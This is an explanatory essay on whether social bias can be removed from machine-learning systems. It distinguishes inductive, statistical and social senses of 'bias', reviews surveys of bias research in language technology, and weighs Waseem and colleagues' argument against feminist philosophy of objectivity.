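# Whether bias can be removed from machine learning

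## What bias and debiasing mean in machine learning

In machine learning, a program derives its own rule from examples instead of following one written by a person. These programs sort job applications, score loan requests and moderate online posts, and many treat some social groups worse than others. Researchers disagree about whether anyone can remove that bias, and some doubt that removing it is the right aim.

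Some of the disagreement is about facts and some is about values, but much of it arises because people use "bias" to mean different things. When Zeerak Waseem and three co-authors argued in 2021 that nobody can remove bias from machine learning, they meant something different by the word than an engineer who reports halving a model's bias.

### A comment filter, stage by stage

Suppose a newspaper wants software that hides abusive comments under its articles. In *Fuck the Algorithm*, Stinson (2022) divides building such a system into choosing a problem, collecting data, designing an algorithm, building a model and putting it to use, and says that bias can enter at any of these stages. The newspaper has already chosen a problem by deciding to hide abuse, when it could have targeted falsehoods or hired more moderators instead.

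Next the editors collect comments, say 10,000 from their archive. If the newspaper has few Black readers, few of those comments will be in African American English (AAE), a variety of English that many Black Americans speak, with its own grammar and vocabulary. This is usually called representation bias, which means that some groups appear too rarely or too often in the training data. *Navigating the muddy waters of bias in artificial intelligence research* (Jarrahi, Karami and colleagues, 2026) lists it among six standard types collected from earlier work. A bigger archive would not remove historical bias, another type on the list, which remains even when the sample is perfectly representative. If the word "gay" occurs on the site mostly in insults, it will also occur mostly in insults in a representative sample, and the finished filter may flag the word itself.

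Annotators then read the comments and label each one "abusive" or "not abusive". The model learns to reproduce these labels. The newspaper treats them as the ground truth, the answers that count as correct in training and testing, but they are still people's answers. *Language (Technology) is Power* (Blodgett, Barocas and colleagues, 2020) describes an experiment in which Sap and colleagues told some annotators about possible dialect differences before asking them to rate tweets. Those annotators were significantly less likely to label tweets with features of AAE as offensive than annotators who rated the same tweets without being told.

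Somebody also has to decide what the model should predict. The target might be whether at least two of three annotators called a comment abusive. That is a proxy, a measurable quantity standing in for what the newspaper cares about, which is presumably whether readers get hurt or driven away. And the designers pick a loss, a formula that turns each error into a penalty. A common one, for a comment with label *y* (1 for abusive, 0 for not) and a model score *p* between 0 and 1, is

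loss = −[*y* log *p* + (1 − *y*) log(1 − *p*)].

The penalty is close to zero when the score is close to the label, and it grows without limit as the score approaches the opposite label. Training adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers inside it, to make the average penalty over all the comments as low as possible.

An average error rate can hide a much higher error rate for a minority. Suppose 9,500 of the comments are in mainstream English and 500 are in AAE, and the filter errs on 2 per cent of the mainstream comments and 20 per cent of the AAE ones. It gets 290 comments wrong, an overall error rate of 2.9 per cent, and anyone who sees only that number will think the filter works. Stinson points out that researchers often assume they should maximise average accuracy, although doing so is a choice that tends to favour the majority.

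The last step is to set the threshold, the score above which the filter hides a comment. If hiding a harmless comment is *c* times as bad as letting an abusive one through, and the scores are accurate probabilities that a comment is abusive, the best threshold is *c*/(1 + *c*). This is 0.5 if the editor thinks the two mistakes are equally bad, and 0.8 if the editor thinks hiding a harmless comment is four times as bad. The editor has to choose *c*, because it can't be estimated from the comments, however many there are.

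Debiasing means any change to the data, the training or the outputs that aims to reduce a stated social bias. The newspaper could collect more AAE comments or have annotators relabel the ones it has. It could add a loss term that penalises unequal error rates. Or it could leave the model unchanged and adjust the scores or thresholds afterwards.

Where people try to remove bias depends on where they think it starts. In June 2020 a tool for sharpening blurred photographs turned a recognisable Barack Obama into a white man. Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Facebook, wrote that machine-learning systems are biased when their data is biased, and attributed the result to training pictures that showed mostly white people. Stinson thinks this explains only some cases, and the British A-level grades of 2020 are a good counterexample. Exams were cancelled because of COVID-19, and a model adjusted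 the grades that teachers had given. The data included every school's past results, so no group was missing. More data of the same kind would not have helped, because the model tied each pupil's grade so closely to the school's record that a pupil at a school with no previous A* could not get one, whatever that pupil had achieved.

Fixing the data can also introduce new errors. In *The Technology of Outrage*, Bridewell, Bello and Bringsjord (2024) imagine a team that finds too few low-income households in its dataset and adds more from one convenient region. The dataset is now balanced by income, but the model's predictions about low-income households fail everywhere else.

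### Four senses of the word

*From Bias to Positionality* (2026) recounts several technical histories of the word "bias." In electronics, bias sets the zero point around which part of a circuit operates, and in a neural network it is a constant that the network adds to a sum. Nobody proposes to remove either of these, but arguments about removing bias mix up four other senses of the word.

The oldest of these meanings of bias within machine learning is inductive bias, the assumptions a learning algorithm needs to generalise beyond its examples. In 1980, Tom Mitchell defined bias as anything that leads a learner to prefer one generalisation to another, apart from "strict consistency with the instances". Gordon and desJardins later quoted and broadened this definition.

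A small example shows why a learner needs inductive bias. Suppose the newspaper's comments are described by only three yes-or-no features, which are whether a comment contains a swear word, addresses another reader, or is in capitals. That gives eight kinds of comment and 2⁸ = 256 possible rules for sorting them. If the annotators have labelled five of the eight kinds, eight rules still fit all the labels. For each unlabelled kind, four of those rules hide the comment and four keep it, so the data give no reason to choose either. The learner needs some extra assumption, such as a preference for short rules. (The no-free-lunch theorem is a related, more general result.) A program with no inductive bias could only memorise its examples and would have no answer for anything new, so inductive bias shouldn't be zero. It can still be badly chosen, however. Bridewell and colleagues give the example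 of fitting a straight line to data that follow *y* = *x*², where no amount of data will make the line accurate.

Statisticians mean something else, an error that leans in one direction. An estimator is biased when its average over many samples misses the true value, so that

bias = (average estimate) − (true value).

If the filter counts 80 abusive comments a day on average when the true figure is 100, its statistical bias is −20. Variance measures the scatter around that average. Statistical bias is often zero, as it is for the mean of a random sample. Whether it should be zero depends on how much variance that adds, since the average squared error of an estimate equals its bias squared plus its variance. An estimator with a bias of 1 and a variance of 4 has an average squared error of 5, which is better than the 9 of an estimator with no bias and a variance of 9. Bias also depends on what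 is used as the true value. For abuse, this is usually the annotators' labels, and a filter with no statistical bias relative to those labels reproduces, on average, any slant the annotators had.

Social bias is a systematic difference in how a model treats or describes social groups that someone judges unjust. Measurement can show the difference, but not whether it is unjust. Developers can often reduce the difference to zero. For example, the newspaper could tune its thresholds until speakers of AAE and of mainstream English lose the same share of harmless comments. But *Bias is a Math Problem, AI Bias is a Technical Problem* (Ghosh and Wilson, 2025) describes a hypothetical model that allocates flu shots and gives priority to older adults and young children. Making that model ignore age would be unfair to the people most at risk. The aim is therefore to remove only unjust differences,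 which is hard to dispute but requires deciding which differences are unjust.

Statistical and social bias overlap, which can cause confusion. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) uses the Austrian public employment service's algorithm to show that "gender bias" can refer both to a statistical error and to an algorithm's amplification of existing discrimination. It recommends speaking of "biases" in the plural. The two can also occur separately. A model that predicts job prospects could be free of statistical error and still help keep women out of work if employers already discriminate against them.

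In its loosest sense, bias means having a viewpoint. Ghosh and Wilson compare being biased to having an opinion, and conclude that nobody can eliminate bias from a dataset or from a model's outputs. They argue that researchers should fix harm instead, and should stop using "bias" and "harm" interchangeably. This kind of bias does seem impossible to eliminate, because somebody has to choose the problem, write the annotators' instructions and set the threshold. A newspaper could not moderate comments without a view about what counts as abuse, though people can object to whose view it uses.

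Ghosh and Wilson base part of their argument on the history of the word, but that history can be read in two ways. "Bias" comes from a French word for a slant and entered English through the game of bowls, where players roll balls weighted on one side. Ghosh and Wilson take this to show that a bias is merely a slant, neither good nor bad. The Princeton philosopher Thomas Kelly tells the same story in an extract from his book *Bias* in the Princeton Alumni Weekly, but he says the weight distorts the ball's course, away from the path it would otherwise take.

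### A departure from what?

Kelly builds his whole account on that idea. In *Bias: A Philosophical Study* (2022), he describes bias as a systematic departure from a genuine norm or standard of correctness, so random mistakes don't count. The norm may be moral, practical, or one of good reasoning. On this account, the filter is biased if it ought to hide comments only for being abusive but hides harmless comments in AAE more often than other harmless ones.

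In *Varieties of Bias*, a review of the philosophical literature, Johnson (2024) credits Kelly with explaining why accusations of bias so often meet a counter-accusation. Each side judges bias by the norm it accepts. A reader who believes in one standard of politeness for everybody will consider an adjustment for dialect biased, while one who thinks words should be judged by what they mean among the people using them will consider it biased not to adjust.

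Kelly's account has awkward cases in both directions. Someone who always pronounces "Gödel" as "girdle" departs systematically from a norm, but nobody would call that bias. People see flat shaded pictures as if lit from above, which lets them perceive depth. Vision scientists call this a bias, though it is mostly helpful. Kelly answers in part that he is offering an explication, a concept refined for use in theory, which may differ from ordinary usage in marginal cases. He also separates a pejorative sense of "bias" from a non-pejorative one. He suggests that the good and bad cases both violate a presumed norm of treating like cases alike. Sometimes that norm has no real authority, as when a donkey midway between two identical bales of hay must choose one to avoid starving.

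Berker (2025), in *Comments on Kelly*, argues that the distinction between the two senses fails in both places where Kelly relies on it. One is this defence against counterexamples. The other is a reply to scepticism about the external world, in which Kelly concedes that we are biased against the sceptic's hypotheses but maintains that we still know they are false. Berker is suspicious of the idea that "bias" has a non-pejorative sense. Kelly replied in *In Defense of Bias* (2025), resisting the suggestion that every non-evaluative use of the word is a misuse.

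Ordinary speech seems to support Kelly. Antony (2022) gives the example of a biased coin, which is bent so that it lands on one face more often than the other, though there is nothing wrong with it. But the dispute matters less for machine learning than one might expect. If Berker is right that "bias" is always a complaint, then "inductive bias" is a misnomer, and every learner's need for it has no bearing on injustice. If Kelly is right, the word has two senses, and an argument that switches from one to the other is still a bad argument.

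Johnson's own theory fits less well with that separation. She holds that a bias is whatever takes a thinker or a program from evidence that fits many conclusions to one of them, and that social biases do this in the same way as the assumption about light. Her examples are an avowed sexist, a well-meaning evaluator and an automated program that all reject the same woman for graduate study in mathematics. On her view, all three have a bias with the same function, although they process information quite differently. Kelly replies that many typical cases of bias are not best understood as cases of underdetermined evidence. An evaluator who ignores an applicant's excellent grades, for instance, seems to have had enough evidence. Johnson grants that her theory needs a further account of what makes bad biases bad, so it still has to be supplemented with a norm.

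Calling a model "unbiased" is incomplete without saying what it is being compared with. *Multi-Test Nation Bias Benchmarking of LLMs with Explicit Unbiased Baselines* (2026) distinguishes bias as a gap from the real world and bias as a gap from an ideal world. Suppose that 90% of nurses in a country are women, and that a language model asked for stories about nurses writes "she" 90% of the time. The model's bias is zero measured against the country as it is, but 40 percentage points measured against a world with equal numbers of men and women in nursing. According to the same paper, most machine-learning research takes the ideal-world view and starts from the premise that all demographic groups should be treated equally.

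Formal definitions of bias also depend on a norm. *AMBEDKAR* (2025), a proposal for reducing bias in language models, counts a model as biased if, for some set of inputs, the distribution of its outputs differs in a structured, repeatable way from a reference distribution of responses that are "intended, justified, or normatively fair". Someone has to decide which responses meet that standard. In other formulas the norm is less obvious. Ghosh and Wilson quote one that takes a stereotype score *s* from 0 to 100 and computes min(*s*, 100 − *s*)/0.5, with 100 as the unbiased result. Models at *s* = 30 and *s* = 70 both get 60, and only a model at *s* = 50 gets 100, so the formula treats an even split as the correct answer. Even types of bias that sound purely technical can depend on a norm. *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025) defines historical bias as a relevant variable's dependence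 on a sensitive characteristic when "in principle it should not" depend on it.

The norm also depends on how people use the system. Alphabetical order can disadvantage an ethnic group, even though it looks neutral. Stinson calculates from US census data that 6.8 per cent of people who identify as Asian or Pacific Islander have surnames beginning with X, Y or Z, compared with 0.75 per cent of white people. In 2020, Toronto-area school boards assigned pupils to online classes in alphabetical order and then ran short of teachers. Pupils at the end of the alphabet, most of them Chinese-Canadian, waited two extra weeks to start school. Stinson also once supervised an exam where students were assigned to halls alphabetically, and all but one of the about 80 students in the hall were Asian. They were not disadvantaged, because the hall had the same desks and lighting as the others.

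### How researchers use the word

Many papers never name the norm. The best-known evidence comes from Blodgett and colleagues, who surveyed 146 papers on bias in natural language processing, the branch of computing that deals with human language. They searched the field's main archive for "bias" or "fairness" in work available before May 2020, and followed citations to find papers the search had missed. They kept papers about social bias in written text and excluded those that used "bias" in other senses, such as inductive bias. They then classified each paper by both the harm it cited as motivation and the harm its technique addressed.

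| Category | Papers with this motivation | Papers with a technique for it |
|---|---|---|
| Unfair allocation of resources or opportunities | 30 | 4 |
| Stereotyping | 50 | 58 |
| Other harmful representation of groups | 52 | 43 |
| Questionable correlations between a system's behaviour and language linked to a group | 47 | 42 |
| Vague or unstated | 23 | 0 |
| Surveys and frameworks | 20 | 20 |

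A paper can fall under several headings, so the columns do not add up to 146. In the top row, thirty papers invoked things like jobs and credit, but only four proposed a way to measure or reduce unfairness in how they are allocated. About a third of the papers (32 per cent) gave no apparent moral reason for their work and often focused on system performance instead. Blodgett and colleagues called the analysis of bias "an inherently normative process" and asked authors to spell out which behaviours are harmful, in what way, to whom and why. The survey is now dated, since it predates general-purpose chatbots and its largest group, 54 papers, dealt with word embeddings, the lists of numbers that stand for words in a model.

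Ghosh and Wilson repeated the 2020 survey for a wider field in January 2025. They screened 727 abstracts from ten years of papers at Association for Computational Linguistics venues and three other conferences (FAccT, NeurIPS and AAAI), then read 189 papers in full. By their count, 155 of the 189 (82 per cent) gave no working definition of bias. Gender was discussed in 151, and 138 of those treated it as binary. Only three papers published after the 2020 survey gave a definition that explicitly followed its advice.

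The 82 per cent figure depends on what counts as a definition. Of the 155 papers counted as lacking one, 61 gave examples instead, and the other 94 evaluated or defined bias purely mathematically, which Ghosh and Wilson do not accept as a definition. If a stated metric counts as a definition, even a narrow one, the shortfall could drop to about 61 of 189 papers, or a third. The sampling was also uneven, since Ghosh and Wilson looked at only the first 250 Google Scholar results for NeurIPS and AAAI. Nor can readers tell from the review whether habits have improved since 2020, because its abstract and introduction give different figures for how many of the papers without a definition are recent (94 of 155 in one, 74 of 136 in the other). Still, the main complaint holds even if metrics count as definitions, because readers can learn from a metric what someone measured, but usually not why a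 high score is bad for anybody.

Jarrahi and colleagues surveyed a much wider range of research. They ran a topic model, a program that groups texts by the words they share, over the abstracts of 6,520 articles published since 2000 that mention bias alongside terms from AI. They found 18 usable topics, only three of which concerned social and ethical bias. They conclude that the research community's understanding of bias is scattered, with some researchers treating it as a tunable parameter, and they call for a more cohesive understanding. Their results support a weaker conclusion, that the word "bias" has unrelated meanings. A search for it also finds papers on the bias field in brain scans and on the constants in neural networks, and the researchers who write those papers aren't disagreeing with anyone about discrimination.

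Bridewell and colleagues argue that this ambiguity fuels disputes over biased algorithms. They describe two arguments they consider common among AI researchers. The first is that people are minds and minds are algorithms, so people are algorithms. The second is that algorithms are mathematical abstractions, which cannot be biased, so algorithms cannot be biased. Together these imply that people cannot be biased, which is absurd. Bridewell and colleagues trace the error to equivocation. A formula such as *y* = *ax* + *b* contains no prejudice, and the computer scientist Pedro Domingos has written in that sense that learning algorithms can't be racist or sexist. The public complaint is about what a trained system does to people once it is in use. Bridewell and colleagues repair the argument by narrowing it to the claim that general learning algorithms are free of societal bias before they are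 given any data. They also suggest keeping "bias" as a technical term for both people and machines, and reserving "prejudice" for persons, who can weigh alternatives against their norms and correct themselves.

The repair is open to challenge. Stinson reads "algorithm" as a set of rules for a particular task, and on that reading a choice such as maximising average accuracy can put a minority at a disadvantage. The charge of equivocation is stronger, and it also applies to the pessimists. One can argue that all learning requires bias, that bias is unjust, and that all learning is therefore unjust, but each step sounds fine only until one asks which kind of bias it means. Bridewell and colleagues come close to equivocating themselves when they write in their introduction that bias is unavoidable, without saying which kind. They go on to show that inductive bias is unavoidable, but say only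 that social bias may persist even when designers have taken care over their assumptions and sampling.

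## The argument that bias cannot be removed

*Disembodied Machine Learning* (Waseem, Lulz and colleagues, 2021) argues that nobody can simply remove bias from machine learning, because subjective choices shape a model at every stage. It is a position paper about language software, with examples but no experiments. Its first author, Zeerak Waseem, now publishes as Zeerak Talat. The argument can be broken into six steps, though the paper does not number them.

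1. Every stage of development involves choices, from selecting and labelling data to training the model and analysing its results.
2. Those choices express the position of whoever makes them.
3. No position is neutral.
4. So no model is free of bias.
5. Calling a model "objective" hides whose position it holds.
6. So the search for objectivity can harm marginalised groups, because it lets a dominant group's outlook pass for everybody's.

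A reader could accept the first four steps, which are about whether bias can be removed, and still reject the last two, which are about whether trying to remove it does damage.

The word "disembodied" in the title describes a view presented as if no particular person held it, a pretence that the feminist theorist Donna Haraway called the "god trick". Waseem and colleagues find such views in designers, data and models. A designer applies methods to data about other people, an annotator may not know what the labels are for, and a model can draw only on the kinds of people and language in its training data.

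### Four examples

The English word "doctor" can refer to a man or a woman, but German has a masculine word, *Arzt*, and a feminine one, *Ärztin*. The classic complaint about translation software is that it translates "doctor" as *Arzt* and "nurse" as *Krankenschwester*, a female nurse. Waseem and colleagues consider this a patriarchal position presented as an objective one, since it gives the more prestigious job to men. The right translation can depend on the context, yet most training methods assume a single correct answer.

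When the English text leaves the sex open, the software does have to choose how to handle it. Even printing both forms is a choice of style, and German speakers argue about it. But often the text makes the sex clear. If 100 passages mention a few lines earlier that the doctor is a woman, and the software writes the masculine *Arzt* in 80 of them, it has made 80 mistakes. People can count those mistakes without agreeing about the politics of gender. Cutting them from 80 to 5 would greatly reduce bias, even if the open cases did not change.

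Even part-of-speech tagging, which means labelling each word as a noun, a verb and so on, can be biased. The standard labels for English come from the Penn Treebank, a collection of hand-labelled text. Waseem and colleagues point out that these labels are based on a theory that linguists developed by studying particular kinds of English. The labels therefore suit those kinds better than other dialects or slang. In AAE, for instance, "she be working" means that she is usually working, and the Treebank has no separate label for this habitual "be".

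*You Reap What You Sow* (Talat, Névéol and colleagues, 2022) cites a 2018 finding that parsers, programs that work out the grammar of a sentence, performed differently on African American English (AAE) when they were trained mainly on white mainstream American English. That fits the argument, but it doesn't show that the labels are at fault. If retraining a parser on plenty of AAE sentences with the old labels closed the gap, the problem would have been missing data.

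The third example is text difficulty. Developers of software that simplifies writing usually ask annotators which words are hard. A French speaker learning English will probably find "commence" easy, because French has *commencer*. A German speaker may find it hard and prefer "begin", which resembles *beginnen*. If the French speaker rates the difficulty of "commence" as 1 and the German speaker rates it as 5, the average of 3 is wrong for both. Separate ratings for each group would help, but Waseem and colleagues add that readers also differ within groups, so no set of labels will suit everyone.

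The last example is the n-word, a racist insult that many Black Americans also use among themselves with different meanings. Someone who treats every use as abuse applies an outsider's view, often a white person's, to everybody. A comment filter built on that view will hide friendly conversation between Black readers. This example comes closest to the harm claim, because the filter silences the people the slur targets.

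### Bias as a quantity to minimise

Waseem and colleagues complain that researchers treat bias as a finite quantity, something they can isolate and then minimise like any other error. In the newspaper's case, a developer might train the filter to minimise

average error + *λ* × |*A* − *M*|,

where *A* is the share of harmless AAE comments that the filter hides, *M* is the same share for mainstream English, and *λ* sets how much the gap matters. When *A* equals *M* the penalty is zero, and the developer may announce that the bias is gone.

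But the formula relies on the labels being correct. If the annotators marked friendly uses of the n-word as abusive, those comments don't count as harmless, so hiding all of them adds nothing to the gap. I think this is the best argument for the complaint.

The formula also covers only one pair of groups. Ten yes-or-no characteristics, such as sex or disability, give 2¹⁰ = 1,024 combinations, and most of those groups would have too few comments to measure. Green and Hu, in *The Myth in the Methodology*, had already criticised the belief that developers can optimise systems according to universal notions of fairness.

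The complaint is hard to reconcile with the advice in the paper's own abstract to accept that debiasing methods "only correct for a fraction of biases", because a fraction implies a total. The phrase presumably means that these methods correct some biases and leave others, which many people who develop them would accept.

### Removing and reducing

If debiasing corrects some biases, the argument doesn't undermine most of the practical work. Even if nobody can eliminate bias, people may still be able to reduce it. The abstract blurs this difference by calling even "mitigating" biases near-impossible, shortly before saying that debiasing partly works.

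Suppose the newspaper's filter hides 20 per cent of harmless AAE comments and 2 per cent of harmless mainstream ones, and better labels cut the first figure to 4 per cent. The newspaper would still have as much of a viewpoint as before, but its site would show 16 more of every 100 harmless AAE comments.

The first three steps of the argument show, at most, that every model has a viewpoint. Social bias is an unjust difference in treatment. To conclude that every model has social bias, Waseem and colleagues would need another premise, that every viewpoint built into a model wrongs some group. The text-difficulty example suggests that they might accept something like this premise, but it is much harder to defend. A model that forecasts the temperature at an airport reflects somebody's choice of instruments and error measure, but it is hard to see how it wrongs any group.

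A defender of the argument can reply that calling bias "lower" requires a norm just as calling it "zero" does, and that the reader who wants one standard of politeness for everybody might call the new labels biased. But people with different norms agree about many cases. This reader and someone who disagrees about the standard could both welcome a change that stops the filter from hiding comments they both find harmless.

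Several other writers hold that bias is inevitable but that developers should reduce it. In *Data, Power and Bias in Artificial Intelligence* (2020), Leavy, O'Sullivan and Siapera wrote that collecting data for machine learning can never be objective, but that changing the data has reduced bias in narrowly defined contexts. They also call eliminating bias "often provably impossible" because definitions of fairness conflict mathematically, a problem that could persist even if everybody agreed on the labels. *Should ChatGPT be Biased?* (2023) argues that developers would have to define "fair" for people with very different perspectives, but urges them to keep reducing bias. *Situated Data, Situated Systems* (2020) recommends making bias transparent as well as reducing it.

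### What evidence the steps would need

Researchers can watch developers work or read their documentation to confirm that they make choices. It is harder to show that those choices express a social position, because researchers would have to give the same task to people from different backgrounds and check whether their choices differ by background or just vary from person to person. Studies of annotators do this for labels. The link to social position is far less obvious for a choice such as the number of layers in a network.

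The claim that no position is neutral is a philosophical one about all positions, so no experiment could prove it. Evidence can still be relevant to particular cases. For example, if annotators of every background give a comment the same label, it matters much less whose position the label expresses, although the annotators might all share a prejudice.

The claim that the word "objective" hides a position is partly psychological, and researchers could test it. They could give the same filter to two randomly chosen groups of moderators, tell one group that the filter is objective and the other that it applies the newspaper's rules, and count how often each group overrules it. The harm claim is causal, so testing it would also require comparing how many harmless comments by marginalised readers stay hidden in each group.

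Waseem and colleagues report no such comparison. They claim only that the search for objectivity *may* cause harm, and one well-documented case would be enough to establish that. Someone deciding whether to give up on objective measures would also want to know how often the search causes harm, and whether the alternatives cause less.

Some known cases come close. *From Bias to Positionality* mentions C4, a large collection of web text whose makers tried to filter out harmful content but also removed text in African American English and LGBTQ text. This harmed marginalised groups, but a crude list of banned words would have the same effect whether or not its makers believed they were being objective.

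Another worry is that a biased model can look neutral because it passes the usual tests. Lim and Pérez-Ortiz (2024), in *The African Woman is Rhythmic and Soulful*, asked GPT-4, an OpenAI language model from 2023, to assign each of 14 words to "Rebecca" or "John". In nine trials out of ten, it assigned all seven family words to Rebecca and all seven career words to John. When they asked why, it called the pattern stereotypical, and when they repeated the task with new names, it mixed the words. A test that only asked the model for its opinions about gender could easily have missed this bias. However, the prompt forced a choice between two names, and the experiment did not examine whether trusting the model to be neutral harmed anyone.

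However, Talat and colleagues cite audits by Joy Buolamwini and others that found significant gaps by gender and race in commercial face-recognition and face-analysis systems. Such an audit depends on labels and error counts that both the companies and their critics can accept, so in this case pursuing a shared standard exposed a disadvantage instead of hiding it.

### The opposite view

Xiaolin Wu and Xi Zhang of Shanghai Jiao Tong University have bluntly argued the opposite view. In 2016 they released a study claiming that an algorithm could infer from a photograph of a person's face whether that person was a convicted criminal. According to Scientific American, they used 1,856 photographs, 730 of them of convicted criminals, and tested the algorithm on the tenth of the photographs not used in training.

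*Responses to Critiques on Machine Learning of Criminality Perceptions* (2017), published after heavy criticism, agreed that AI research needs policing for the good of society, but objected that some critics had misrepresented the researchers' motives. It also maintained that machine learning is neutral and that people can use it to correct human prejudice.

The claim is defensible if "neutral" describes a general learning algorithm before it receives any data, but the dispute was about a trained model. Its labels were convictions, which depend on police, prosecutors and judges. If courts convicted people with certain faces more readily, the model would learn to associate those faces with criminality. Testing it on unseen photographs would not expose the problem, because their labels come from the same courts. Schnoebelen (2017), in *Goal-Oriented Design for Ethical Machine Learning and NLP*,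 also used a model that detects criminality to show how training data, categories and outcomes go wrong, and argued that designers should include the goals of the people affected.

The claim that machine learning can help correct prejudice is stronger, and the 2021 argument doesn't refute it. People might use a model of past criminal sentences to find that judges punish some defendants more heavily than others for the same crime. But the model can't determine which differences between defendants justify a different sentence. People have to decide that, and the model can then help them apply their standard consistently.

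### Who has adopted or disputed the argument

In the 2024 workshop paper *Bias, Subjectivity and Norm in Large Language Models*, Poibeau explicitly adopts the argument. He holds that debiasing needs a norm and that no such norm exists, since opinions and tastes have no universal ground truth. Yet he still wants developers to completely eliminate biases that cross legal and ethical boundaries, and to soften those that merely reflect opinion. Sorting biases this way requires a norm. The law can provide one, and developers can measure a model against it even if it isn't universal.

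Talat's later work is less pessimistic about measurement than the 2021 paper. Talat and colleagues regard bias as inherent in these systems, but they want developers to explain it and, if possible, minimise it. They note that developers had evaluated fewer than half of the 25 largest language models of the time for bias. They also warn that bias measures can create a "veneer of fairness" while marginalisation continues. For this they cite the 2021 paper, among others, which argued that the harm occurs but did not measure it.

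*From Bias to Positionality* reaches a similar conclusion to the 2021 paper, but only for general conversation with a language model, where it argues that there is no outside standard to measure bias against. It accepts the term "bias" for systems that make decisions about people, because a law or a benchmark can supply that standard. This narrower claim is easier to defend than one about all machine learning, though the distinction between the two kinds of use is not sharp. Translating "doctor" into German is not a decision about a person, but *Arzt*, the masculine form, is still wrong when the text describes a woman.

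The closest thing to a rebuttal also comes from Talat. In *Subjective Isms?*, Cercas Curry, Abercrombie and Talat (2024) object to treating every annotator's view of racism or sexism as equally valid. They think offence is subjective, because only the reader knows how offended he or she is, but that whether a statement is racist or sexist depends on stereotypes a culture shares, so there is a ground truth for a given time and place. Some annotators are better placed to recognise it, so a minority with the relevant experience may be right when the majority is wrong.

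The two papers are partly compatible. Waseem and colleagues deny that anyone can judge without a standpoint, but they can still hold that some judgements are better than others. The 2024 paper, however, allows for a kind of error that the earlier argument tends to obscure. If a culture's norms determine whether a comment is racist, a filter can misclassify it, and developers can count and reduce such mistakes. Cercas Curry and colleagues recommend labelling hate and offence separately, which would let an annotator mark a friendly use of the n-word as offensive to some readers without calling it racist.

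Developers would still have to decide which culture's norms to use. Talat and colleagues give the example of the statement that parental leave is for mothers, which they say is a stereotype in the United States but not in Sweden, where both parents share the leave. A company that runs one filter in both countries must choose between the two norms or keep a separate set of labels for each. Cercas Curry and colleagues concede that even within one culture, it is probably impossible to recruit annotators who can recognise every instance.

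## Whether giving up neutral objectivity leads to relativism

Anyone who accepts that no position is neutral still has to explain what is wrong with a biased filter. Suppose the newspaper's editor says that hiding friendly comments in AAE is fine by his standards. A critic can reply that it isn't fine by hers, but under relativism, the view that no standpoint is better than any other, she has only reported that their standards differ. If the 2021 argument leads to relativism, it undermines its own objection to harming marginalised groups.

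Waseem and colleagues took much of their case against objectivity from Donna Haraway, a biologist and philosopher of science. Haraway had seen the danger of relativism decades earlier, and in the essay they cite she attacks it as firmly as she attacks false claims to neutrality.

### Haraway's two god tricks

In the 1980s, some scholars who studied science treated it as a kind of rhetoric, in which researchers win by persuading the right people. In *Situated Knowledges*, Haraway (1988) admits that this view attracted her because it gave feminists a way to contest hostile scientific claims. But she grew nervous that treating scientific theories as only texts gave feminists one more excuse for not learning physics. She wanted to hold that all knowledge depends on its history while keeping "a no-nonsense commitment to faithful accounts of a 'real' world".

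Haraway explains her view through eyesight. She calls the claim to see everything from nowhere the "god trick". One of her examples is a book for the National Geographic Society's hundredth anniversary, which presents colour-enhanced pictures of the outer planets as if readers were looking at the planets themselves, although somebody had to reassemble the pictures from digital signals. A dog has few cells for seeing colour and uses a large part of its brain for smell, so it perceives the world differently from its owner. Every eye and every camera registers some things and misses others.

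An infrared photograph of a planet can be accurate even though it shows heat and leaves out visible colour. Someone who knows which sensor took it can work out what it would miss and compare it with a picture from another instrument, but a viewer who believes it simply shows how the planet looks has no reason to check. This is one way to understand Haraway's claim that "only partial perspective promises objective vision". She still uses the word "objectivity", but for knowledge whose holders admit where it comes from and take responsibility for it.

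Haraway counts relativism as a god trick too, and calls it the "perfect mirror twin" of totalisation, the claim that a single view covers everything. A person who declares all positions equal has to survey them all from above, and does not have to answer for any of them.

She also doesn't think that people with less power are always right. She prefers their standpoints because they are, in principle, least likely to let anyone deny that knowledge involves interpretation. She says these standpoints are not "innocent" and need the same critical examination as any other. She warns more powerful people against romanticising them or claiming to speak from them. Being a woman or a labourer isn't enough to make someone see critically. On this view, an AAE speaker's verdict on the filter is valuable evidence but can be wrong.

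*The world as witty agent* (2024) argues that philosophers of science often reduce Haraway's account to the idea that knowledge belongs to a place and a time, leaving out her claim that the world takes an active part in producing knowledge. Haraway compares the world to Coyote, the trickster of Native American stories from the Southwest, because it surprises people who think they have mastered it. She declines to call her view realism, but if the world can surprise investigators, they can find out they were mistaken.

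### Assumptions that a whole community shares

The philosopher Sandra Harding also wanted to keep objectivity, but she thought the usual version was too weak. In *Rethinking Standpoint Epistemology* (1993), she grants that scientific method is fairly good at removing values on which researchers differ. When several teams repeat an experiment, one team's prejudice shows up as a result that the others don't get. But if all the teams share the prejudice, they will agree, and the method gives them no reason to look for it.

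The same thing can happen when annotators vote. Suppose three annotators each have a 10 per cent chance of marking a harmless comment as abusive, and their mistakes are independent. The chance that at least two of them are wrong is 3 × 0.1² × 0.9 + 0.1³ = 0.028, or 2.8 per cent, so voting removes most of the error. Now suppose all three believe that a phrase AAE speakers use as a joke is a threat. They will mislabel every joke that contains it, and hiring 300 more people with the same belief won't help. The newspaper may take their agreement as proof that the labels are good.

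Harding's remedy, which she calls "strong objectivity", is to study researchers as critically as they study everything else. That includes how they choose problems and define concepts, steps that philosophers had often placed outside scientific method. Because people rarely question assumptions that suit them, she wants research to start from the lives of marginalised people. In an example she takes from the sociologist Dorothy Smith, women do most of the cleaning and caring for others, which frees men in ruling groups for abstract work, and those men may come to see the women's work as natural. Someone who starts from the women's lives will ask why this work falls mainly to them and how that affects the economy and the family.

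According to Harding, marginalised lives provide the questions for research, but not the answers. A researcher doesn't need to have lived such a life. Hegel was never a slave, yet he argued that the relation between master and slave is easier to understand from the slave's side.

Harding accepts that people believe different things, but denies that their beliefs are equally good. One of her examples is the claim that women's uteruses wander around their bodies when they take mathematics courses, which is not as true as its denial. She suspects that relativism appeals mainly to dominant groups, who sometimes can't bear to concede more than that a view is "valid for you." Relativism can also be convenient for one side of a dispute. If a manager tells the editor and his critics that they are all right from their own perspectives, the editor gets what he wanted because the filter keeps running.

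The philosopher Helen Longino looks for objectivity in how a community handles criticism. Evidence supports a theory only given background assumptions, and these can let in personal preferences. Longino therefore wants people with different points of view to criticise one another, in a way that provides "genuine and mutual checks" and doesn't spread one person's outlook to everybody. Rolin, in *Philosophy of Science*, lists Longino's four conditions. She requires a community to have recognised places for criticism, respond to that criticism, share some standards, and give its members equal intellectual authority except where their expertise differs.

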